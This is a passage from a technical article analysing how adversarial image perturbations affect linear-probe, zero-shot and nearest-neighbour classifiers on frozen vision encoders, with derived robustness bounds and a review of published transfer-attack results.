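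The perfect record is not quite a proof of safety, because Theorem 2 depends on the largest displacement that any perturbation within the budget can cause, which PGD may not find. An image that appears to meet the condition could therefore fail it under a stronger attack.

Nern and colleagues also suggest that most images meeting the condition at 8/255 would still be classified correctly at twice that budget, because robust accuracy at 16/255 was higher than the share of images meeting the condition. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust accuracy was 18.4% and the share was 11.3% in that run. The suggestion is plausible, since those images lie furthest from a boundary relative to their displacement, but the totals don't show that the same images were classified correctly.

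The average displacement is useful by itself because a user can measure it on unlabelled images before training any probe. Attacks moved the ImageNet encoder's features by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet's own images, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy collapsed on the last two. Nern and colleagues had to enlarge the tiny images in those two datasets about eight times or more, so they looked very unlike the encoder's training images. An encoder may resist attacks only on images similar to those it was trained on.

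### What happens to the loss

Theorem 1 of Nern and colleagues limits how much an attack can raise a linear probe's loss, whether or not any label changes. For classification the loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. The argument has two steps:

1. If no score changes by more than c, the cross-entropy changes by at most 2c. The correct class's own score contributes up to c, and the softmax's average over all the scores contributes up to another c.
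2. The score of class j changes by wⱼ·Δ, which is at most ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Δ‖ in size.

Averaging over a set of images gives

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ 2 · maxⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ · average of the largest ‖Δ‖

For images outside the tested set, the theorem adds a sampling error of C√(log(2/ρ) / 2n), where C is the highest possible loss, n is the number of tested images and ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, this is about 1.4% of C.

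The bound held in all six cases in the table, but it was between about 12 and 55 times the measured rise in loss. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest weight vector had length 4.4 and the average displacement was 0.98, so the bound allowed the loss to rise by about 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. The bound is loose because each step in its derivation assumes the worst case, and the worst cases rarely occur together. The displacement would have to line up with the longest weight vector, and the scores would have to change in the most damaging combination.

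Because the weights appear in the bound, Nern and colleagues recommend keeping them small. When they added a penalty on large weights, the longest weight vector in the same case shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This doesn't show that fewer predicted labels changed, because halving all the weights and biases would also halve the bound without moving any boundary. Mousavi and colleagues similarly note that scaling the weights up lowers the training loss on correctly classified examples without moving the boundaries. Weight size affects how confident a probe looks, but the distance from a feature to an error depends on the ratio in Theorem 2.

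### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification follows the same rule as a linear probe without biases, but it uses only directions. Let u = z/‖z‖ be the image feature scaled to length one, and pⱼ the similarly scaled feature of the prompt for class j. The score is the cosine u·pⱼ, and the safe radius for changes in u is

r = min over j ≠ y of (u·p_y − u·pⱼ) / ‖p_y − pⱼ‖

An angle is more natural here, since an attack on u can only turn it. The label holds as long as the attack turns the feature by less than arcsin r. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derived an equivalent threshold on the cosine between the clean and attacked features, which must satisfy, for every rival j,

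cos(z, z + Δ) > √(1 − (u·p_y − u·pⱼ)² / (2(1 − p_y·pⱼ)))

The fraction under the root is the square of the ratio above, because two unit vectors satisfy ‖p_y − pⱼ‖² = 2(1 − p_y·pⱼ).

Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the right prompt and 0.25 with a rival, and the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8. The lead divided by the distance between the prompt embeddings is 0.05/0.632, or 0.079, so the feature can turn by about 4.5° in any direction before the rival's cosine is higher. If the prompts' cosine were only 0.5, the same lead would allow just 2.9°. A given lead allows a larger turn when the prompts are similar, because a displacement then tends to change both cosines together. However, similar prompts usually produce smaller leads.

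A zero-shot safe angle cannot exceed 90°, but attacks on ordinary encoders can turn features further. For example, Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack turned DINOv2's class token by about 143°.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved a simpler inequality, which limits the change in the cosine with any single prompt p:

|cos(z + Δ, p) − cos(z, p)| ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / max(‖z‖, ‖z + Δ‖)

"Robust CLIP" bounds how much the cosine similarity between an image feature and a text embedding can change when the feature moves from z to z + Δ. The paper uses the bound to justify FARE, a fine-tuning method that keeps an image's feature close to the one the original encoder gave it. The proof works for any two vectors, so it also covers clean and attacked features. Both cosines are dot products with the same unit vector, so they differ by no more than the distance between the two features after each is scaled to length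 one. Dividing both features by ‖z‖ puts them ‖Δ‖/‖z‖ apart. Rescaling the second to length one moves it by at most another ‖Δ‖/‖z‖, since the lengths of z and z + Δ differ by at most ‖Δ‖. The cosine therefore changes by at most 2‖Δ‖/‖z‖. Swapping the two features gives the same bound with ‖z + Δ‖ in place of ‖z‖, and the smaller bound applies.

In the worst case, the right prompt's score falls by 2‖Δ‖/‖z‖ and a rival's rises by as much, so the label holds if ‖Δ‖ is below ‖z‖/4 times the lead. This bound is cautious. The exact distance to the boundary between two prompts is ‖z‖ times the lead, divided by ‖p_y − pⱼ‖. Since ‖p_y − pⱼ‖ is never more than 2, the exact distance is at least twice the bound, and it is 6.3 times the bound for prompts with a cosine of 0.8. The bound is useful because it holds for every possible prompt.

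A safe angle gives a guarantee about images only if there is also a proven limit on how far an attack can turn the feature. Xia and colleagues obtain this limit by averaging the features of many noisy copies of the image. They add small trained networks before and after the frozen encoder to reduce the effect of the noise. They limit the total length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel value. With a CLIP encoder and a length of 0.5, they could guarantee that the cosine between clean and attacked features stayed above 0.5 for 37.2% of ImageNet images, and could guarantee the label for 72.6%. At a length of 0.75, the figures were 0.8% and 63.6%, so many labels were safe even though the features might have moved a long way.

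Those labels came from a trained head that compares features with one learned vector for each of only 50 classes. Xia and colleagues also used the same protected encoder to match photographs from the COCO dataset directly to captions. At a length of 0.5, they could guarantee the top caption for only 3.6% of photographs. They attribute this lower figure mainly to narrow margins. COCO has thousands of captions, many with overlapping meanings, so the best wrong caption is often almost as close to the photograph as the right one.

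### Nearest-neighbour classification

A kNN head has no weights, and its safe radius depends on how much closer z is to stored images of the right class than to those of the rival class. Take two classes and an odd number of neighbours, k = 2m − 1, so that m votes are a majority. Let a be the distance from z to the m-th nearest stored image of the right class, and r the distance to the m-th nearest of the rival class. The right class wins if a < r, because at least m of its images and at most m − 1 rival images then lie within distance a of z, so at least m of the k nearest images belong to the right class.

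The label is safe if

‖Δ‖ < (r − a) / 2

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, by which moving the feature by Δ changes its distance to any stored image by at most ‖Δ‖:

1. At least m images of the right class were within a, and they are now within a + ‖Δ‖.
2. At most m − 1 rival images were closer than r, so at most m − 1 can now be closer than r − ‖Δ‖.
3. If 2‖Δ‖ < r − a, then a + ‖Δ‖ < r − ‖Δ‖. The m-th nearest image of the right class is still closer than the m-th nearest rival, and the right class still wins.

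The same test works for more than two classes if all the wrong classes are treated as one, but it becomes more conservative. With 1,000 classes, a class can win with far fewer than half the votes, and the test then gives no guarantee. For kNN by cosine similarity, the proof applies to features scaled to length one, because cosine similarity and distance then rank neighbours in the same order. The proof does not cover weighted votes, where one very close image of a wrong class can outweigh several more distant images of the right class.

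The half-gap is often smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because it assumes that a single displacement moves the feature directly away from one class's images and directly towards the other's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, derived a sharper bound. A rival image xⱼ becomes closer than an image xᵢ of the right class only when the feature crosses the plane halfway between them, whose distance from z is

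Cᵢⱼ = (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

or zero if xⱼ is already closer. For each rival image, their bound takes the m-th largest of these distances over the right class, then the m-th smallest of the results over all rival images. It is never smaller than the half-gap. The numerator equals the difference between the two distances times their sum, and the sum is at least ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖, so each Cᵢⱼ is at least half the difference.

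For k = 1, Wang and colleagues could also compute the exact smallest perturbation. They applied kNN directly to the pixels of handwritten digits, without an encoder, and found an average of 1.491. The lower bound was 1.370, or 92% of the exact value. In a test with only the digits 8 and 0, raising k from 1 to 9 lowered the bound slightly, from 2.268 to 2.183, but increased the smallest perturbation their attack found from 2.494 to 3.786. The true minimum for k = 9 lies between 2.183 and 3.786, so the bound alone can't show whether using more neighbours helps.

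Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, explain why computing the exact minimum distance is infeasible for k > 1. Each possible set of nearest neighbours has its own region of space, and an exact method has to check every region with a wrong label. The number of regions grows exponentially with k. When an encoder produces the features, flat boundaries in feature space correspond to complicated curved surfaces in pixel space, so even an exact distance in feature space doesn't give the smallest change to the image.

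If each class has a single centre cⱼ, choosing the nearest centre to a feature z is the same as choosing the highest value of cⱼ·z − ‖cⱼ‖²/2, so this distance-based head has the same boundaries and safe radii as a linear head. Some researchers nevertheless expect distance-based heads to be inherently more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the percentage by which one displacement changes a dot-product score and a distance. In a ResNet-50 classifier, the angle between a feature and the weights of a wrong class is typically close to 90°, so their dot product is close to zero and a small displacement can change it by a large percentage while hardly changing the distance. But the label depends on which class scores highest, not on percentage changes. Wang did find that a small network with a distance head kept high accuracy under attacks that defeated an ordinary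 one. However, each network was trained with its own head, so the features differed as well.

### A worked example with all three heads

The same displacement can affect the classifiers differently, as an invented example shows. All the image features lie on a circle of radius 1, so an angle describes each one. The attacked image belongs to class A, and its clean feature is at 0°.

- Stored images of class A are at −10°, 0° and 10°.
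- Stored images of class B are at 35°, 50°, 60° and 70°.
- The prompt for A points towards −20° and the prompt for B towards 50°. Both also rise out of the circle's plane by the same amount, 0.6, along a third axis.

The zero-shot boundary is halfway between the prompts, at 15°. The shared rise adds the same amount to both cosines, so it does not change the label.

For kNN with k = 3, a class needs two votes, so m = 2. As the feature turns towards B, its second-nearest A image becomes the one at 0°, and its second-nearest B image is the one at 50°. The boundary is at 25°, where these two images are equally far from the feature.

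The linear head uses the average of each class's stored features as the centre cⱼ in the formula above. Class A's average points to 0° and class B's to about 54°. The boundary falls at about 27°, since the averages are slightly inside the circle and differ in length. A probe trained in the usual way would put its boundary somewhere else.

| Shift of the feature | Zero-shot | 3-NN | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
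| 20° towards B | B | A | A |
| 26° towards B | B | B | A |
| 20° away from B | A | A | A |
| 80° towards the third axis | A | A | A |

The shifts of 20° towards B and 20° away from it are equally long, but only the first changes a label.

The formulas give safe radii, measured as straight-line distances, of 0.259 for zero-shot classification and 0.449 for the linear head. For 3-NN, the half-gap gives 0.335, which is half the difference between the distances to the second-nearest A image (0.174) and the second-nearest B image (0.845). This corresponds to a turn of only 19°, although the boundary is at 25°. The half-gap is smaller because it allows for the feature moving away from the A image at 10°, whereas a turn towards B at first brings the feature closer to that image. The sharper bound of Wang and colleagues gives 0.423, which is exactly the straight-line distance to the 25° boundary.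 For the zero-shot head, the inequality of Schlarmann and colleagues guarantees a radius of only 0.059, compared with 0.259 from the formula.

In the last row of the table, the feature moves a distance of 1.29, almost three times the largest of these radii, but no label changes because the movement is almost at right angles to the differences between the classes. The zero-shot and linear heads do become less confident. If a softmax is applied to ten times the scores, the probability of class A falls from 91% to 60% for the zero-shot head and from 98% to 64% for the linear head. The 3-NN vote is still three to none for A.

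That unanimous vote is misleading, because a tiny further displacement could change the label. The three A images are now about 1.29 away and the nearest B image is 1.31 away, and the half-gap has dropped from 0.335 to 0.023. A vote count does not include the neighbours' distances, whereas a confidence score based on those distances would have changed sharply. In measurements on a real encoder, confidence scores also changed differently where accuracy fell by similar amounts.

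The order in which the heads fail depends on where the prompts and stored images lie. If the prompt for B were at 80° instead of 50°, the zero-shot boundary would move to 30°, and zero-shot classification would fail last instead of first. Adding one more stored B image at 30° would move the 3-NN boundary from 25° to 17.5°, but the linear boundary only from about 27° to 24°, because one image affects an average less than it affects a vote among three neighbours.

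## One attack measured on all three classifiers

The direct way to test which head errs first on a real encoder is to give all three the same attacked images, since geometry alone cannot determine the answer. Inkawhich and colleagues did this in 2023, and no other published experiment seems to come as close. Their linear probes and kNN heads had almost equal accuracy under attack, but the two heads' confidence changed very differently.

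### The encoders, the tasks and the attack

Inkawhich and colleagues downloaded eight CLIP models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, three from OpenAI and five from LAION, a non-profit that publishes its own CLIP models. Six of the image encoders are vision transformers and two are ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design. They later tested DINOv2 and SWAG too. SWAG is a Meta encoder trained to predict the hashtags of photographs.

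The four tasks were Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), Food-101 (101 dishes) and two subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 100 classes. The tasks and their test images follow *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022).

The attack is "Away From Start", which lowers the cosine between the attacked feature and the clean one. It ran for 20 rounds at 16/255, twice the budget of most experiments described so far. Besides random resizing, Inkawhich and colleagues used momentum to help the perturbations transfer to other encoders. Each step then follows a running sum of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

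gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, with μ = 1

At μ = 1, directions from earlier rounds keep their full weight, so a direction that helps in many rounds outweighs one that helps only once. When the attacker uses several surrogate encoders, the perturbation has to move the features of all of them.

### Zero-shot accuracy

Without an attack, the eight models classified between 80% and 94% of images correctly, depending on the model and the task. In the table, the first number in each cell is the white-box accuracy (%), measured on the encoder the attacker used to compute the perturbation. The second is the black-box accuracy, averaged over the CLIP models the attacker did not use.

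| Surrogate | Oxford Pets | Food-101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.7 / 49.9 | 0.0 / 17.8 | 1.6 / 63.3 | 0.5 / 51.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 1.2 / 46.1 | 0.0 / 13.1 | 1.0 / 60.5 | 0.4 / 46.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 7.0 / 57.6 | 0.2 / 19.7 | 8.2 / 69.6 | 3.3 / 56.0 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 1.0 / 31.6 | 0.0 / 13.6 | 0.5 / 53.4 | 0.2 / 40.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.5 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 7.2 | 3.6 / 45.2 | 1.4 / 30.2 |
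| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.2 / 16.4 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 2.7 / 39.8 | 1.3 / 26.6 |
| LAION B/32 and H/14 | – / 7.9 | – / 2.1 | – / 25.8 | – / 15.3 |
| LAION B/32 and H/14, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | – / 4.0 | – / 1.5 | – / 20.5 | – / 10.4 |

White-box accuracy never exceeded 8.2%, and in 19 of the 24 cases it fell below what random guessing would score.

Black-box accuracy varied much more and depended heavily on the task. Perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 left accuracy at 17.8% on Food-101 but 63.3% on ImageNet-20. Differences in the margins between classes probably explain much of this gap. Many of the 101 dishes look alike, so a modest shift in the features is enough to change the label, whereas the 20 ImageNet classes are further apart. Accuracy was lower for every surrogate with 100 ImageNet classes instead of 20.

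LAION's ViT-H/14 was the best single surrogate on all four tasks, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest its size may be the reason. The three LAION transformers do rank by size, but OpenAI's largest encoder, ViT-L/14, was the worst surrogate on all four tasks and the hardest to attack directly. Perhaps 20 rounds were too few for that encoder.

The results for individual pairs of encoders support this suspicion. On Oxford Pets, perturbations computed on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 left that encoder with 7.0% accuracy. Perturbations computed on LAION's ViT-H/14 left it with 7.2%, and those from the three-encoder surrogate left it with 2.8%. The surrogate attack, which did not use the target encoder, lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, so the white-box figures are not the lowest accuracy that an attack at this budget could reach.

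Adding DINOv2 to the two CLIP surrogates strengthened the attack mainly against the ConvNeXts. On Oxford Pets, accuracy fell from 10.6% to 4.2% on the smaller ConvNeXt and from 19.7% to 7.7% on the larger one. Accuracy on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 hardly changed (4.0% to 4.3%). DINOv2 differs from CLIP in training method and from the ConvNeXts in architecture, so adding it may make the perturbation rely on image patterns that many kinds of network respond to.

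Two controls rule out the simplest objections to a budget of 16/255. The first was random noise, which had very little effect at the same nominal strength. Noise drawn uniformly between −16/255 and 16/255 has a root-mean-square size of about 9/255, whereas an attack may use the full 16/255 at every pixel. The attack can therefore be larger than the noise, but by less than a factor of two, which is far too little to explain the difference in their effects.

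To test weaker perturbations as a second control, Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the Oxford Pets attack at several strengths with the two LAION surrogates. About half the full strength of 16/255 did as much damage to ViT-H/14, one of the surrogates, as the full strength did to encoders outside the pair. The larger ConvNeXt needed a stronger perturbation than LAION's ViT-L/14 for the same damage, but 8/255 severely damaged all three encoders.

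### Linear probes and nearest neighbours on the same features

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the other two heads, a linear probe and kNN, only on Oxford Pets. They fitted both to the features of the whole training set and then classified the attacked test images. The target encoders were the ViT-L versions of DINOv2 and SWAG. The surrogates included the ViT-B versions of these models but not the ViT-L versions, so every result is black-box, though some surrogates are closely related to the target.

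The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. "CLIP pair" means LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14.

| Surrogate | DINOv2-L, linear probe | DINOv2-L, kNN | SWAG-L, linear probe | SWAG-L, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP pair | 38.1 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 3.2 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| SWAG-B | 70.3 | 71.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| CLIP pair and DINOv2-B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CLIP pair and SWAG-B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

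Each row contains two pairs of results in which the encoder, images and perturbations are the same and only the classifier differs. Across the ten pairs, kNN was never less accurate than the linear probe, but its advantage averaged only 1.0 percentage points and never exceeded 2.9. Changing the surrogate had a much larger effect, with the accuracy of the same DINOv2 probe ranging from 2.5% to 70.3%.

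The small kNN lead in eight of the ten pairs, with ties in the other two, is weak evidence of a systematic difference because the pairs share one set of test images and just four trained heads, so they are far from independent. The figures also show the accuracy remaining after the attack rather than the accuracy lost. On clean ImageNet images, Oquab and colleagues measured DINOv2's linear probe 2.8 points above its kNN head. If the probe had a similar lead on clean Oxford Pets images, it would have lost a few points more than kNN did.

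The size of the displacement makes this close agreement less surprising. Both heads err when an attack moves a feature far past both their boundaries, and both are right when it hardly moves the feature. They can disagree only about features that land between their boundaries, and few features land there when an attack succeeds, or fails, on almost every image. The DINOv2 results fit this explanation. The gaps were largest, at 2.9 and 2.1 points, where accuracy was between 30% and 41%, and smallest, at 0 and 0.5 points, where almost every prediction was wrong.

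Two classifiers with 40% accuracy could be right about quite different images, so equal accuracy does not mean that the two heads failed together. Only an image-by-image count would show how often both heads failed on the same image.

### Which encoders transfer to which

Perturbations transferred better from DINOv2 to SWAG than from SWAG to DINOv2. Those computed on DINOv2-B reduced the SWAG probe's accuracy to 14.7%, while those computed on SWAG-B left the DINOv2 probe at 70.3%. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar imbalance among detectors that use frozen encoders to identify AI-generated images. Attacks between CLIP and Swin, another vision transformer, succeeded about 56% of the time. Attacks from either model on DINOv2 succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, although perturbations computed on DINOv2 transferred to both CLIP and Swin.

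*Backbone is All You Need* says DINOv2 is resistant because of its register tokens and refinements in its architecture. Register tokens are extra tokens that absorb unusually large values that would otherwise appear in some patches. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Inkawhich and colleagues used the original DINOv2, which had none.

Although DINOv2 resisted perturbations made with other model families, those made with DINOv2-B alone cut the accuracy of DINOv2-L to 3.2%. Adding the CLIP pair to the surrogate lowered it only to 2.5%. Against SWAG, three encoders from other families (the CLIP pair and DINOv2-B) worked better than SWAG's own smaller version, reducing accuracy to 4.9% rather than 10.6%.

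These transfers are much stronger than those that Pulfer and colleagues found in 2025. Their perturbations, computed on DINOv2-B, left DINOv2-L with 81.4% accuracy on Imagenette. At 40 dB, those perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 1% of the pixel range, whereas 16/255 allows up to 6.3%. They also used plain PGD, without momentum or resizing, and tested on ten easily separated classes instead of 37 breeds. All these differences favour the 2023 attack, so the two results do not conflict.

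### Measuring confidence

A classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them to every image, even an image that fits none. For example, a pet classifier will label a photograph of a bridge as a breed. Many systems therefore compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score and reject images that score too low. Here, "out of distribution" means outside the task's classes, not outside the encoder's training data.

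For zero-shot classification, Inkawhich and colleagues used the maximum concept matching (MCM) score of Ming and colleagues. It applies a softmax to the cosines between the image and all the prompts, then takes the largest value:

MCM(x) = maxⱼ exp(cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(f(x), g(tᵢ)) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax amplifies differences between cosines. Ming and colleagues normally set it to 1, which keeps the scores close together. For example, an image with a cosine of 0.30 to one of 37 prompts and 0.20 to each of the others has an MCM score of 0.0298, compared with 0.0270 for an image equally similar to all 37. The detector depends on how the scores rank the images, and their absolute values mean little.

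For the linear probe, the score was the highest class probability. For kNN, it was the largest share of the neighbours' votes.

Two measures describe how the attack changed these scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every clean image with every attacked one. It equals the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked image. Where scores can tie, as vote shares often do, each tie counts as half, in the form that *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* gives:

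AUROC = P(s_clean > s_attacked) + ½ P(s_clean = s_attacked)

A value of 100% means that every clean image scores higher than every attacked one, and 50% means that the score separates the two groups no better than chance.

FNR95, the false negative rate at 95%, is the share of attacked images that fail when the user sets the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass. An attack that left the scores unchanged would give an FNR95 of about 5%.

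Inkawhich and colleagues count high values as a success for the attacker, whose aim in their work is to make the system reject valid images. But a rejected image cannot enter the system under a wrong label, so for a user who fears unnoticed mistakes more than refusals, high values mean the detector is catching the attack.

### Zero-shot confidence under attack

The zero-shot scores fell sharply. In the white-box tests, AUROC ranged from 91.8 to 99.6 and FNR95 from 50.4% to 99.3%. For Oxford Pets on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the threshold rejected 76.8% of attacked images. Ming and colleagues found a rejection rate of about 98% for unrelated natural photographs with the same encoder and task.

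Rejection was less reliable on ImageNet-100. With the same encoder, 49.6% of attacked images passed the threshold but only 0.4% kept the right label, so at least 49.2% passed with a wrong label. Ming and colleagues also found this task harder without an attack, rejecting about 67% of unrelated photographs.

Moving a feature farther from its clean position does not always lower confidence. Perturbations computed on LAION's ViT-B/32 reduced that encoder's accuracy on Oxford Pets to 1.0%, and its threshold rejected 69.3% of the images. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was slightly more accurate on the same images, at 3.6%, but rejected 93.6% of them. An attack computed on the encoder itself may move a feature far enough to bring it close to a wrong prompt, which would raise its MCM score again.

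Inkawhich and colleagues also ran the reverse attack, which starts from random noise and moves the image's feature towards the prompt for a chosen class. For each of two tasks, they made 1,000 such images using the two LAION surrogates and 500 rounds of optimisation. On LAION's ViT-H/14, one of the surrogates, every image received the chosen label and passed the threshold. The noise images usually scored higher than real photographs of the classes on Oxford Pets (AUROC 0.2) and almost always did on ImageNet-20 (AUROC 0).

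The noise images also worked on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which the attacker had not used. For Oxford Pets, 77.8% received the chosen label and 69.4% passed the threshold, with an AUROC of 79.6. For ImageNet-20, the figures were 94.0%, 82.6% and 71.6. Most of these images were less convincing than a typical real photograph but still passed the threshold, which AUROC alone would not show.

### Linear-probe and kNN confidence under attack

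In the same ten pairs, the two trained heads had almost equal accuracy, but their confidence diverged. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FNR95.

| Surrogate | DINOv2-L, linear probe | DINOv2-L, kNN | SWAG-L, linear probe | SWAG-L, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP pair | 95.8 / 79.2 | 72.3 / 47.8 | 98.1 / 91.5 | 91.1 / 76.7 |
| DINOv2-B | 98.7 / 92.7 | 87.2 / 57.8 | 96.2 / 75.9 | 78.2 / 44.4 |
| SWAG-B | 88.0 / 45.9 | 46.2 / 14.4 | 97.2 / 83.9 | 83.8 / 58.1 |
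| CLIP pair and DINOv2-B | 99.2 / 95.5 | 89.6 / 65.5 | 98.4 / 91.6 | 92.3 / 74.2 |
| CLIP pair and SWAG-B | 97.2 / 84.6 | 78.2 / 51.6 | 98.2 / 91.6 | 92.3 / 76.9 |

The linear probe had a higher AUROC than the kNN head in all ten pairs, by 5.9 to 41.8 points, and a higher FNR95, by 14.7 to 34.9 points. With DINOv2-B as the surrogate and DINOv2-L as the target, both heads mislabelled more than 96% of the images. The probe's threshold rejected 92.7% of them, and the kNN threshold rejected 57.8%.

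The only AUROC below 50 is 46.2, for SWAG-B perturbations on the DINOv2 kNN head, so vote share ranked attacked and clean images slightly the wrong way round. The attacked image had the higher vote share in 53.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half. AUROC can fall far below 50 when an attack pushes images deep into a wrong class. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier reduced the AUROC of several detectors to below 1 out of 100.

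The AUROC of 46.2 is odd alongside the FNR95 of 14.4%, because attacked images failed the threshold almost three times as often as clean ones but also scored higher in more of the pairwise comparisons. Both can be true if the attack made unanimous votes and badly split votes more common. Suppose five neighbours vote on each image, and 70% of clean images have unanimous neighbours, 25% have four in agreement, and 5% have fewer. If 81% of attacked images had unanimous neighbours and 14.4% had fewer than four in agreement, the AUROC would be about 46.

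The way the calculation treated ties is worth checking, though. If ties counted as zero instead of half, the figure could be 46.2 even if the neighbours of attacked images agreed less often than those of clean images, which would be a much less surprising result.

### Why the vote share reacts less

The simplest explanation is that the kNN scores are coarse. Inkawhich and colleagues used the kNN function from the Python library scikit-learn and don't report the value of k for this experiment. By default, *KNeighborsClassifier* uses five neighbours with equal votes. If they kept that default, the winning class's share of the votes could take only five values, from 1/5 to 1. A linear probe's winning probability can take any value between 1/37 and 1, so it can change even when all five votes stay the same.

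A coarse score produces ties, which pull AUROC towards 50. In an invented example, 80% of clean images have unanimous neighbours and 20% have four in agreement, while 60% of attacked images have unanimous neighbours and 40% have three in agreement. Twice as many attacked images as clean ones lack a unanimous vote, but the AUROC is only 64 because almost half of the comparisons between clean and attacked images are ties. Ties alone give exactly 50, so an AUROC of 46.2 would also need some attacked images to score strictly higher than clean ones.

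Neighbours that agree on a wrong class would supply such images, and the published numbers show that this happened often. The share of attacked images that passed the threshold is 100% minus FNR95. Even if every correctly labelled image was among them, the rest must have had wrong labels:

share accepted with a wrong label ≥ (100% − FNR95) − accuracy

For DINOv2-B perturbations against the DINOv2-L kNN head, this gives a minimum of 42.2% − 3.7% = 38.5% of all attacked images. For the linear probe, the minimum is 4.1%. Over the ten pairs, the minimum ranges from 11.2% to 39.5% for kNN and from 0 to 9.4% for the probe. The threshold that 95% of clean images pass may have required only three or four matching votes, so the neighbours need not have been unanimous. Attacked images bunch together in Inkawhich and colleagues' maps of feature space, which suggests a way that many images could end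 up with the same few neighbours.

A flatter softmax could explain the probe's side of the difference. If the winning class leads each of 36 rivals by 8 points, its probability is 98.8%. If the attack halves every lead, the label stays the same but the probability falls to 60.3%, and at a lead of 2 points it is 17.0%. All five neighbours might still belong to the right class, as in the invented example where a sideways displacement lowered the softmax confidence but left the vote unanimous.

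The probe lost confidence in many labels that stayed correct under attack. With the CLIP pair as surrogate, the DINOv2 probe labelled 38.1% of attacked images correctly, but only 20.8% of all attacked images passed its threshold. At least 17.3% of attacked images, nearly half of those labelled correctly, therefore had the right label but fell below the threshold. For SWAG-B perturbations, which left most labels correct, the minimum was 16.2%.

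This is consistent with a flatter softmax but does not prove it, since the top class's probability also falls when just one other class scores almost as high. The individual probabilities would distinguish the two cases, because one close class cannot lower the top probability much below 50%, whereas 36 classes tied with the top class could lower it to 1/37, or 2.7%.

kNN confidence may therefore react weakly because it counts votes rather than because it relies on neighbours. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses a different score, the distance from the test feature to its k-th nearest stored feature after scaling both to length one. This distance can grow while the votes stay unanimous. It works well on DINOv2 without an attack, separating ImageNet photographs from unrelated ones with an average AUROC of 92.18 in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with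 Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Computing it on the attacked images of Inkawhich and colleagues would show how much of the gap the vote count causes.

### What differs besides the head

The Oxford Pets test with the CLIP pair as surrogate covered all three heads on the same encoder, LAION's ViT-L/14. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 91.7% to 3.3%, and the threshold rejected 98.4% of the attacked images. Inkawhich and colleagues plotted confidence scores for the linear probe and the kNN head. For both, the scores of attacked pet images almost overlapped with those of textures, plants and places. This supports the view that the displaced features disrupt every head, but the plots don't compare the heads' accuracy.

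The accuracy figures in the two tables cannot show whether zero-shot prompts are more vulnerable than linear probes. Perturbations made with the CLIP pair reduced zero-shot accuracy to 3.3% on LAION's ViT-L/14 and linear-probe accuracy to 38.1% on DINOv2-L. But the surrogates were CLIP encoders, so their perturbations should work better on another CLIP encoder. The same perturbations reduced the accuracy of SWAG's linear probe to 11.0%, far below that of DINOv2-L's, which shows how much the encoder alone can matter.

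The evidence that linear-probe and kNN accuracy match is sounder, but it comes from one task, Oxford Pets, which has few classes and many labelled images per breed. The two classifiers' decision boundaries could differ more on a task with many more classes or only a few labelled images per class.

The attack also targeted only the encoder. An attacker who knows the head could look for the smallest change that crosses its decision boundary, and the head with the smaller safe radius might then fail first. An attacker could also target the confidence score. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) aimed perturbations directly at CLIP's OOD score for telling apart two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Perturbations of at most 1/255 reduced the AUROC from 94.68 to below 10. The linear probe's high AUROC in the 2023 tests therefore doesn't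 show that its confidence would expose an attacker who was trying to keep that confidence high.

Later work attacks nearest-neighbour scores used for anomaly detection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence for systems that find manufacturing defects by comparing frozen DINOv2 features with a few stored examples. Its 20-round PGD attacks at 8/255 target defect scores, so they do not establish how a kNN classifier compares with a linear probe.

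### Newer encoders

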